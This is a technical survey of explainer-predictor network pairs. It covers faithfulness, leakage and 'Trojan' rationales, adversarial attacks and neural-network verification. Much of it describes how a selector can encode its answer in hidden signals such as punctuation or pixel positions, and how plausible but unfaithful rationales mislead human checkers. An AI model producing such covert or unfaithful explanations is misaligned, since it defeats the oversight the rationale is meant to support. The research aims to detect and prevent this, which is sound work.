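# Using a second neural network to explain and verify the predictions of a first

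## How prediction and rationale are paired, and what "verify" can mean

A neural network is a program that computes its output from thousands, sometimes billions, of numerical weights, which training has tuned on examples. People cannot read the reasons for a prediction from those weights. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have therefore built pairs of networks in which one, the *predictor*, makes a prediction and the other, the *explainer*, gives a reason for it in a form that people can follow. The explainer's output is called the *rationale*, and it may be marked words, a heat map, a sentence or a worked solution. The builders of such pairs often argue that the rationale also lets someone verify the prediction before relying on it.

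*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) uses a beer review as its example. The reviewer calls the beer delicious, praises its "very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and comments on its limited carbonation and its aroma. The reviewer gave it five stars for look and four for smell, and the predictor has to work out such ratings from the text alone. For the look rating, the explainer marks the phrase about colour, which a reader can see is praise for the beer's appearance. Lei and colleagues also had more serious uses in mind, such as medicine, where people must be able to "verify and understand the underlying basis" of a decision.

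It is less obvious what a person verifies by looking at the marked phrase. It might be that the beer looked good, or that the predictor relied on that phrase. Neither claim implies the other, and how well a rationale can support either depends first on where the explainer is placed relative to the predictor.

### Where the explainer sits

In Lei and colleagues' design the explainer acts before the predictor and limits what reaches it. An explainer of this kind is a *selector*. It takes the whole review $x$ and produces a mask $h$, a string of ones and zeros that keeps some words and blanks out the rest. The predictor receives only what is left:

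$$m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x)$$

Here $m_s$ is the selector, $m_p$ is the predictor, and $\odot$ applies the mask. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this order select-predict. Its advantage is that masked words cannot reach the predictor. Putting the explainer first is not enough to ensure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explain-then-predict systems in which the predictor receives a written explanation together with the full input, so it can make its prediction without using the explanation.

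The explainer can also run after the prediction is made, taking the input and the answer and producing a rationale. The prediction loses no accuracy, because the explainer cannot change it, but nothing in this order connects the rationale to the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a way to connect them, called predict-select-verify. The predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then looks for a subset of words on which the same predictor, run again, gives the same answer. "Verify" here means only that the selected words are enough to reproduce the answer. They need not be all the evidence the predictor used, and many different subsets may pass for the same review.

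In the remaining arrangement, the explainer is a second model that makes its own prediction, and the system treats agreement between the two models as confirmation. For example, a second beer classifier might receive only the sentences about appearance. If it also predicts five stars, the system accepts the rating; otherwise, it raises an alarm. Agreement is weaker evidence if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. If both classifiers have learned to treat long reviews as favourable, they will agree on some ratings that are wrong.

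### Three claims under one word

Verifying a prediction can mean checking any of three claims. The *correctness claim* is that the prediction is right. The *reason claim* is that the predictor arrived at it for the stated reason. The *integrity claim* is that nobody has tampered with the input. Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A system might wrongly classify it as negative and mark "disappointed" as the reason. The selector could have already chosen "negative" because of the word "Iran", which happened to go with negative reviews in training, and passed along "disappointed" because human annotators mark words like that. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would then change the classification to positive. The integrity claim holds because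 nobody has altered the review, but both the classification and the reason given for it are wrong.

Suppose a brewery adds the phrase about the ruby red-amber colour to a review of a murky, flat beer. The selector marks the phrase, and the predictor gives five stars for look because of it. The claim about the predictor's reason is true, even though the phrase was planted and the rating is wrong.

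Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a long, mixed review of a book holder illustrates correctness alone. The review describes the holder as sturdy but a little too expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. A selector passes only the word "nice" to the predictor, which correctly returns "positive". Any weighing of the clamps against the sturdiness happened inside the selector, and the rationale "nice" shows none of it. A customer who suspected that sturdiness had played no part could not check this from the rationale. If the seller had also padded the review with a few compliments, only the claim that the prediction is correct would still hold.

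Selectors can also fail the reason claim through *leakage*, in which the selector decides the answer itself and passes it on through which parts of the text it marks. For example, it might mark commas when the answer is "positive" and full stops when it is "negative", or mark the beginning of the text for one class and the end for the other. The content of the rationale then explains nothing. To see whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the masks alone, without the text. With masks from Lei and colleagues' method on film reviews, it was 69 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50 percent. This shows that the masks contained a signal the predictor could have used, but not that the predictor used it.

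### Faithful and plausible rationales

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), another paper by the same two researchers, helped to fix the standard vocabulary for the reason claim. A rationale is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. A network that has learned to imitate human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible rationales, but nothing ensures that they are faithful. Leakage can have the opposite result. Many researchers count a highlight as faithful if the predictor received nothing else, so even the row of commas qualifies, though it would convince nobody. That standard is too narrow for judging a selector and predictor together. If the selector made the decision based on "Iran" and then highlighted "disappointed", the highlight does not show what determined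 the outcome, whatever the predictor received.

The main concern is a rationale that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a rationale, and assumes the rationale is the model's actual reasoning. If the rationale is convincing but unfaithful, it may do more harm than giving the judge no explanation.

Asking people whether a rationale looks right does not verify the reason claim, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the rationale. Measuring whether the rationale improves their decisions does not verify it either. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an invented heat map, a display that scores each word by its supposed importance. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with the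 map because sensible-looking maps accompany correct answers, even though every score is arbitrary. The map therefore helps users check the correctness claim but not the reason claim, and a successful user study cannot show which of the two a rationale supports.

Researchers therefore test rationales by changing the input. Sun describes the two usual tests for marked words: *sufficiency* asks whether the prediction stays the same when only the marked words remain, and *comprehensiveness* asks whether the model's confidence drops when they are removed. Both tests give the predictor text with words missing, which it may never have seen in training, so a change in its output may reflect the unusual input rather than the missing reason. For rationales written as sentences, one test inserts a word that changes the prediction and then checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Sun still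 counts faithfulness as an open validation problem in 2026, because nobody can observe the model's true reasoning and compare it with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated this difficulty and called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that tuning language models, the newest explainers, on human feedback could make their explanations less faithful, even though this is the usual way of making the models helpful. This is a conjecture, but a reasonable one, because raters can reward an explanation for sounding right but have no way to reward it for accurately describing the model's computation.

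### Tampering, and what the attacker may do

The integrity claim needs some account of who might tamper, and how. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a wrong prediction. In the most studied version, as defined in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the attacker starts from an ordinary input $x$ and looks for a misclassified input $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. For a photograph, $\epsilon$ may limit how much any single pixel can change, so that a person sees the same picture.

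An attacker who has the network's weights can search for $x'$ methodically. Training lowers the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output is, by adjusting the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input so that the loss goes up:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}(x_i + \alpha\, g_i)$$

In this formula, $g_i$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ pulls the result back to within $\epsilon$ of the original. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) mentions a thousand such steps as an example. Attackers outside the laboratory often use simpler methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 pages for which the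 detector's output was uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, all of which vary from case to case. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless and has no interest in the reverse error. They may change the program a lot, provided it still does its damage. On what the attacker knows, Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that designers should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and should keep secret only something replaceable, like a key. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, a successful attack with larger changes is informative but does not refute the claim. For a predictor with an explainer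 attached, Kerckhoffs' principle implies an attacker who knows about both networks and can attack both at once.

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker moves after the defenders have specified everything, and can study any later repair to the defence as well. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen of them, all from leading conferences, and got around every one, mostly with attacks simpler than those the defenders had tried. The defenders had often made the mistake of reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since each defence needs an attack fitted to it.

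Detecting a doctored input does not appear to be easier than classifying it correctly, so integrity may not be the easiest of the three claims to check. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that bypassed ten detection methods, and a later result that detection is as difficult as defence. They also report that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. A doctored input may therefore fool both networks in a pair, which matters when their agreement is treated as confirmation.

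### Testing and verification

In software engineering, "verification" has a stricter sense than any of the uses above. Goodfellow and Papernot applied this sense to neural networks in 2017, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. *Testing* means trying the system under several conditions and watching for defects, while *verification* means producing a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. Finding $n$ failing inputs through testing establishes a lower bound, that at least $n$ exist. Security requires grounds for confidence in an upper bound, that at most $n$ exist, which further testing does not provide.

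Carlini and colleagues illustrate the gap between random testing and deliberate attack with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the fault, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may find the fault directly. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack didn't work. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that a model that resists a quick one-step method may still fail against a slower search.

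By this standard, most of what is called verifying a prediction with a rationale is testing. Rerunning the predictor on the marked words gives a definite result, but only for one input. A good record on a thousand reviews, or against every known attack, doesn't limit how many failures there could be on other inputs.

Goodfellow and Papernot wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." The tools that existed then could prove only that a network's predicted class stays constant in a small neighbourhood around a given input. Nobody can list all the inputs that would need such a proof, and researchers kept the neighbourhoods small so that people would agree that everything inside belongs to one class. A proof also requires a statement of which inputs the system should handle, and no one has written one for film reviews or photographs.

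The tools have developed since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest in which each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove that the property holds for every input in the stated set, produce a counterexample, or return no answer. A correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Such a proof is a *formal guarantee*, but it depends on the tool's software being correct. To catch tools that report a false property as proven, the organisers include a benchmark with planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. The largest network in the contest has 138 million weights, but Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Verification of text models is especially limited. The contest's sentence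 classifiers have about 4,000 weights each. A separate language model first turns every sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the tools try to prove that the small classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside a box drawn around the numbers for a sentence and its known paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

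## A selector that chooses the words the predictor may read

Lei and colleagues trained their selector and predictor on beer reviews, using only the rating that came with each review, rescaled from stars to a number between 0 and 1. Neither network was shown which words people considered relevant. The selector is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. It makes one pass in each direction and gives every word a probability of being kept. A random draw from these probabilities produces the mask $h$. The predictor, another recurrent network, then estimates the rating from the words that remain. In a second version of the selector, the probability for each word also depends on which earlier words it has kept, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

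### How the two networks learn together

Training lowers a single cost for both networks:

$$\mathrm{cost}(h,x,y) = \big(m_p(h \odot x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t h_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |h_t - h_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted rating and the reviewer's rating $y$. The second adds $\lambda_1$ for every marked word. The third adds $\lambda_2$ at every point where the marking starts or stops, so a phrase adds less to the total than the same number of scattered words. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$.

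Take an invented review, "tastes stale, but lovely creamy foam on top." The reviewer gave five stars for look, so $y = 1$. Punctuation marks count as words, which makes ten in all. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$ and made-up outputs for the predictor, three possible masks cost the following:

| Marked words | Number of words | Starts and stops | Penalty | Predictor's output | Total cost |
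|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely creamy foam | 3 | 2 | 0.0021 | 0.9 | 0.0121 |
| lovely … foam | 2 | 4 | 0.0030 | 0.9 | 0.0130 |
| on top | 2 | 2 | 0.0018 | 0.6 | 0.1618 |

The full phrase scores better than the two scattered words, although it is longer. Marking "on top" incurs only a small penalty, but it gives the predictor too little information. These small penalties add up in real reviews, which average 145 words. Keeping every word would add a penalty of 0.0435 at this rate, about five times the squared error of the best predictor that Lei and colleagues trained on full texts.

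The mask creates a difficulty for training. Networks learn through small adjustments to their weights, which requires the cost to change smoothly as the weights do, and a word is either in or out. Averaging the cost over all possible masks would smooth it, but a review of 145 words has $2^{145}$ masks. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few masks per review and rely on an identity:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{cost}(h,x,y)\, \frac{\partial \log p(h \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

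Here $\theta$ is the selector's weights and $p(h \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to mask $h$. Each training step makes the sampled masks less likely in proportion to their loss, so masks with lower loss become more likely relative to those with higher loss. The predictor learns from the same samples in the usual way. Because a few samples give a noisy estimate, *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaced the yes-or-no draws with random numbers between 0 and 1 that are often exactly 0 or 1. Ordinary gradients can pass through these numbers, and the new version made smaller prediction errors on the same beer reviews.

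To test the rationales, Lei and colleagues used 994 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect it describes. The selector for appearance marked 14 percent of the words, and 96.3 percent of those came from sentences about appearance. The selectors for smell and palate each marked 7 percent of the words, of which 95.1 percent and 80.2 percent came from sentences about the right aspect. An attention model, which weights words without removing any, reached 80.6 percent for appearance, 88.4 percent for smell and 65.3 percent for palate. Ratings for different aspects of the same beer tend to rise and fall together, which would let a predictor estimate the appearance rating from words about taste. To reduce this correlation, the researchers trained on subsets of reviews where the ratings diverged more.

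These results are good evidence that the selector finds the right topic, but weaker evidence that it finds the reason for a rating, because the annotators labelled whole sentences. A selector that marked only the full stop at the end of each sentence about appearance would score 100 percent.

### What the mask guarantees

The argument for treating such a rationale as verification needs no test score, because the design prevents the predictor from using any word it never received. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, call this advantage "certification of exclusion". A heat map computed after the prediction only estimates which words mattered, whereas the mask determines which words the predictor can use in every review, including reviews that nobody has tested. If the predictor received only "lovely creamy foam",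 the review's words about a stale taste played no part in its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg list practical uses for such a guarantee. A developer could separate errors where the selector marked the wrong words from those where the predictor misjudged the right ones. Someone disputing a decision could object that the system ignored an important passage, or that the marked passage does not justify the outcome.

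Both uses assume that the selector only gathers evidence and that the predictor alone makes the judgement, but nothing in the design ensures this. The selector reads the whole review, and every word in it can affect which words it marks. The stale taste can therefore still influence the rating by changing which words the predictor reads. The guarantee holds for the predictor alone but not for the two networks together, which is why replacing an unmarked word in the film review about Iran could reverse the classification.

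### A mask that carries the answer

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe an extreme form of leakage in which the selector marks a single comma as the rationale for every negative review and a single full stop for every positive one. The selector and predictor together are then as accurate as the selector's hidden classification.

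On the review above, this code also has a lower penalty than a genuine rationale. The final full stop counts as one word with one start, so its penalty is $0.0003 + 0.0006 = 0.0009$. A predictor that has learned the code returns exactly 1, so there is no error to add. The phrase "lovely creamy foam" would have a penalty of 0.0021 even if the predictor rated it perfectly. The penalties that Lei and colleagues introduced to keep rationales short and readable therefore favour a code that people cannot interpret.

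Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved a general form of this in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. A feature here is one word or pixel of the input. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and every extra feature raises the penalty, then a jointly trained selector and predictor at their optimum use at most one feature. When the class is uncertain, different masks can stand for different degrees of confidence. Joint training therefore favors leakage, although in practice it often stops short of the optimum. The high precision on beer reviews suggests that Lei and colleagues' training stopped short in this way. Their task was also less prone to leakage, because matching a fractional rating gives the selector more detailed feedback than matching a binary label.

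Jethani and colleagues came very close to the optimum in an experiment on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. They used L2X, a selector and predictor pair from 2018, and let the selector show the predictor only one pixel. The pair classified 96.0 percent of the digits correctly, against 97.8 percent for a network that saw the whole image. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits; the selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

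To measure how much information the pixels themselves contain, the researchers trained a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel had a 50 percent chance of being kept. These random choices were unrelated to the digit, so the evaluator had no code to learn. Given the pixels L2X had chosen, it was right 11.4 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, accuracy with L2X's selections fell from 75.0 to 54.0 percent under the same kind of evaluation. A more common check is to train a new predictor on the selector's own masks, but this would have missed the fault because the new predictor can also learn the code.

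Jethani and colleagues also found that a selector may mark only relevant features and still leave out a decisive one. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes heart imaging the most useful evidence about the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to pass on, without marking the troponin itself. The predictor can then infer whether the level was abnormal from the kind of image it receives. A doctor reading the rationale would see a sensible image but would not learn that a blood test determined the choice. In synthetic data with a feature of this type, L2X marked the feature in only 24 to 62 percent of cases, though it mattered in all of them.

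Jacovi and Goldberg call rationales that carry information in a form the user would not look for "Trojan explanations." Besides using commas and positions, a selector can signal a class by passing on nothing typical of any class, so that the predictor chooses the one class that has no typical words. To look for such signals in trained systems, they gave a small classifier only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of capital letters and various punctuation marks. For film reviews, the classifier recovered the decisions of a system built on Lei and colleagues' method 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent when it received the same information about the full review. This modest difference, like the earlier result with masks alone, shows a signal that the predictor could have used. Training the two networks separately, as a 2020 method named FRESH does, lowered the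 success of the mask-only classifier on film reviews from 69 to 54 percent. On news articles in four categories, the classifier could still identify the class from FRESH's masks 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

The other failure that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, the dominant selector, needs no code. In their film review example, the word "disappointed" is an unreliable sign of a negative review on its own, because people also write "not disappointed". But suppose the selector passes the word on only when "Iran" has already led it to predict "negative". Among the rationales that reach the predictor, "disappointed" then accompanies negative labels as reliably as "Iran" does, and the predictor learns to treat it as a sign of a negative review. Counting commas would not expose this, and a person reading the rationales would find nothing odd. The method is supposed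 to select words first and then predict, but here the selector has made a hidden prediction before selecting them.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a recipe. It starts with an ordinary classifier trained on full texts. A selector marks the first word of a text if the classifier returns "positive" and the first two words if it returns "negative". A predictor then learns to recover the answer from the marked words. The resulting system is as accurate as the opaque classifier inside it and no easier to understand. To disguise the scheme, the selector can instead mark the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the classifier's answer. A single network can then learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, so that no separate classifier remains to be found. The result looks exactly like a selector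 and predictor working as intended. The paper concludes that accepting a rationale from a selector one does not understand is no different from accepting a bare prediction.

They also tested whether people can understand a selector by watching it. They replaced single words in sentences from film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice", and kept only the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 23 percent of cases for a selector trained with sampled masks and in 34 percent for one of the kind Bastings and colleagues introduced. For the second selector, over 70 percent of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten examples of a selector's choices and had to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to what guessing would give.

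Unstable rationales do not prove leakage, since several sets of words may support the same answer equally well. The student result bears more directly on verification, because ruling out a hidden decision requires some idea of what the selector will do, and these students had almost none.

### Making the leftover words useless

A selector that marks only a comma leaves all the real evidence behind. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, used this to detect and discourage the code, which they call *degeneration*. They added a third network that tries to predict the label from the unmarked words. Let $L_p$ be the predictor's loss on the marked words and $L_c$ the third network's loss on the rest. The selector pays an additional penalty:

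$$\max\{L_p - L_c + d,\ 0\}$$

The penalty disappears only when the leftover words are worse for prediction than the marked ones by at least the margin $d$. If the selector marks just the full stop in the beer review, the third network still receives "lovely creamy foam" and classifies the review easily, so the selector incurs the penalty. Marking the phrase avoids it. Carton, Mei and Resnick had independently built a similar three-network game in 2018 to find personal attacks in social media posts.

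Yu and colleagues tried the penalty on a selector that was especially prone to the problem because it was given the label an ordinary classifier had predicted from the full text. On beer reviews with 10 percent of the words marked, the predictor reached 87.1 percent accuracy with this selector, but only 68.4 percent of the marked words were in the right sentences. Adding the third network raised that share to 85.7 percent, while accuracy fell slightly to 86.2 percent. A harder test used only the sentences about appearance, so that finding the right topic was no longer enough. A classifier that read only the unmarked words was 85.8 percent accurate without the third network and 73.6 percent accurate with it. Guessing would have been about 50 percent accurate, so much of the evidence still lay outside the rationale.

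Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector can get a perfect score on this test by marking all the informative words and still add its signal to them. In the beer review, it might mark "lovely creamy foam" and the full stop. Nothing useful remains for the third network, so the penalty is zero, but the predictor may still respond only to the full stop. The longer rationale is more likely to mislead a human checker because it looks so reasonable. Yu and colleagues proved that their objective is optimized when the rationale is sufficient for the prediction, leaves too little information in the remaining words, and is short and continuous. These conditions don't specify which part of the rationale the predictor uses.

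Chang and colleagues made the code harder to use with an early form of training against a misleading explainer. For the class "positive", one selector takes positive reviews and marks evidence that they are positive. A rival selector marks evidence for "positive" in negative reviews, and a third network tries to tell the two kinds of rationale apart. A full stop no longer works as a signal, because the rival can find one in any review. It is harder for the rival to find praise for the foam in a review of an ugly beer. The first selector therefore does best with words that are common in positive reviews and rare in negative ones. The proof of this treats a review as an unordered collection of words that occur independently of one another, which is a strong simplification for phrases such as "not disappointed", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

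### Keeping the predictor from learning the code

A code works only if the predictor has learned to decode it. Jethani and colleagues therefore train the predictor in the same way as their evaluator, on inputs masked by coin flips, and never let it adapt to the selector's choices. The selector is still trained using the predictor's output, but it can now improve that output only by selecting features that are informative in themselves. On the handwritten digits, this pair reached 93.8 percent accuracy, and the independent evaluator reached 86.7 percent using the same selections. The researchers also asked two radiologists to rank four methods by whether the regions each method marked were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. Over 50 X-rays, the new method had an average rank of 1.08, and the best of the other three averaged 2.29.

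Training the predictor on random fragments removes the code more thoroughly than a penalty on leftovers does, but it lowers accuracy by a few points. It also doesn't prevent a dominant selector. A predictor trained on random fragments of film reviews will have learned, correctly, that "disappointed" leans negative. A selector that has settled on "negative" because of "Iran" can still choose "disappointed" to produce that answer. The rationale would then misstate the reason for the prediction, even though the predictor was interpreting the word correctly.

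Liu and colleagues examined the same weakness using the full text, and observed that a predictor trained only on rationales can misjudge complete reviews. One such predictor for hotel reviews classified the marked words well but labelled nearly all the complete reviews negative on service. Another labelled every review negative on cleanliness. They call the underlying problem *rationale shift*, in which the marked words no longer mean what the full review means and the predictor has adapted to the difference. In the extreme case, the rationale is only punctuation.

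Their repair uses a second predictor, $m_t$, which they train on full reviews and then freeze. The selector has to find words from which both predictors get the right label:

$$\min\ \big[\, H(y,\, m_p(h \odot x)) + H(y,\, m_t(h \odot x)) + \Omega(h) \,\big]$$

Here $H$ measures the error of a predicted class, and $\Omega$ penalizes length and scatter much as the original penalty did. The frozen predictor takes no part in the joint training, so it cannot learn a code in which, for example, a lone full stop stands for one class.

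To test the repair after a bad start, Liu and colleagues first taught the selector a code. They trained it to mark the opening word of positive reviews and leave it unmarked in negative ones, until this signal matched the label about 75 percent of the time. After normal training, they compared the marked words with human annotations using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 for a perfect match. The original method ended with 87.6 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 8.8. The version with the frozen predictor had 78.6 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 49.7. A user who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the original method, even though its rationales were almost meaningless.

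The frozen predictor learned from complete reviews and now has to judge fragments, for which its output may be arbitrary. Jethani and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues, had criticised this weakness in related methods. Agreement with human annotations is also a measure of plausibility, so it exposes a selector that marks commas but would give a high score to a dominant selector that imitates human rationales. Stronger networks may make the problem worse. When BERT, a pretrained language model, replaced the small recurrent networks, the original method's F1 score on beer appearance was only 20.5, while the repaired version reached 72.8. Liu and colleagues suspect that powerful models can exploit very small deviations in the marked words, but they regard the matter as unexplained.

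### False correlations from clean data

One might hope that careful data collection would help. If punctuation has no connection with the label in the data, the predictor should have no reason to rely on it. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, explain why this hope fails. Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop, so that its presence reveals nothing. Early in training, the selector happens to mark the full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Of the 100 rationales that contain a full stop, 60 now belong to positive reviews. In symbols, with $T$ for the pattern and $g$ for the selector:

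$$P(\text{positive} \mid T) = 0.5 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(\text{positive} \mid T, g) = 0.6$$

The predictor receives only the words the selector passes on, so it learns the second probability. Its improved predictions reward the selector for marking full stops in positive reviews, which increases the imbalance. This can happen even if no one biased the data and neither network started with a code.

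In the paper's main demonstration, the selector picked 10 percent of the words in each review at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised chance patterns more than it had learned a stable code. The experiment shows that a predictor readily fits whatever it receives, but it is weaker evidence that selectors exploit this.

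Better evidence comes from an attack that Liu and colleagues based on their analysis. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", selecting only the full stop from a negative review can make it give the wrong answer. They trained a second selector to choose words from each review that would make the predictor return the opposite class. It succeeded very often against ordinary selector-predictor pairs. When they trained the predictor to give both classes equal probability on the attacker's selections, the attack succeeded about half the time, as expected by chance. This training also improved the overlap between the selected words and human annotations in all nine beer-review comparisons with the original method, at best raising the F1 score from 48.8 to 57.8.

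Reviews with mixed opinions complicate this repair, because the attacker may pick genuine criticism from a favourable review, and the predictor should not learn to ignore criticism. Liu and colleagues argue that it will not if real praise is more frequent in positive reviews than in negative ones. A larger limitation is that the attacker is also a trained network and may miss subtler patterns. It also uses only words already in the review, so the result does not cover outsiders who add their own text.

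### Giving up the restriction

The most direct way to stop a selector from controlling the predictor is to let the predictor read the full text. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, train one network that classifies the full text and, in the same pass, scores how strongly each word supports each class. Training also feeds the network two altered versions of the text, one that keeps the high-scoring words and one that fades them out, and adjusts the scores until the network can identify the correct class from the first version but not the second. The altered texts do not affect how the network classifies, so it cannot learn a code from them, and Brinner and Zarrieß expect no loss of accuracy.

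Jacovi and Goldberg compiled results in which pairs built on Lei and colleagues' method made 22 percent more errors on film reviews from one collection, and 38 percent more on beer reviews, than comparable networks reading the full text. But a single network lacks the selector's advantage, because its prediction may draw on any word in the review, marked or not. Whether the marked words were the ones that mattered must again be tested.

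## The same word selectors when an attacker adds text

Restricting what the predictor reads might also protect it from tampering. Suppose someone adds "The tea looks horrible." to a review that praises a beer's appearance. A model that reads the full text may count "horrible" against the beer. If a selector leaves the added sentence out, the predictor has the same evidence as before. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* to ask whether selectors built for explanation also make predictions harder to manipulate.

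The protection depends entirely on the selector, which also receives the added sentence. It has to identify a remark about tea as irrelevant to a beer, which is much the same judgement that the full-text model gets wrong. Even if the selector leaves the sentence out, the added text moves the original words to new positions, and Chen and colleagues thought this could disturb the predictor.

### Added sentences in five tasks

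Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of selector, each paired with a predictor, and gave every network its own copy of BERT. VIB scores each word or sentence and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones. SPECTRA computes its mask by solving an optimisation problem, without random draws. The selectors marked single words in two tasks, rating the appearance of beers and the cleanliness of hotels from reviews, and whole sentences in the other three. In FEVER, the predictor judges whether a passage supports a claim. In MultiRC, it judges whether a proposed answer to a question is right, and in SQuAD it finds the answer in a paragraph.

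None of the models were trained on attacked text. Adding random strings of words or random sentences from Wikipedia lowered scores by only one or two points, for both selectors and full-text models. Adding sentences written to resemble the task lowered scores much more. For example, for the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the attack adds "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the passage, which doesn't change the correct answer. The table gives scores before and after this stronger attack, averaged over insertion at the start and at the end of the text. Scores are percentages of correct predictions, except for SQuAD, where they measure overlap with the correct answer.

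| Task | Full-text model | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The selectors lost fewer points than the full-text model on every task except the hotel reviews, and Chen and colleagues call them generally more robust on that basis. A user would care more about the score after the attack. On SQuAD both selectors ended below the full-text model because they had started much lower, and on MultiRC all three finished within a point of one another. Both selectors clearly beat the full-text model on beer reviews, but only VIB did on FEVER. The gain on beer reviews was large, and the attacked full-text model scored below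 the 68.9 percent that always guessing the more common class would have achieved.

VIB was more likely to select the attack sentence than an average sentence, presumably because the attack resembles the claim or question. VIB keeps 40 percent of the sentences in a FEVER passage, so a random choice would include the attack 40 percent of the time. VIB included it 56 percent of the time when it came first in the passage. On MultiRC, VIB keeps 20 percent of the sentences and included the attack in 36 percent of cases.

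On FEVER, VIB's accuracy did depend on what the rationale contained. It was 91.1 percent when the rationale included the evidence that human annotators had marked and left out the attack, 83.3 percent when it included both, and 73.6 percent when it included only the attack. Some of the difference may come from passages that are hard for both networks, but the pattern is consistent with the mask protecting the predictor.

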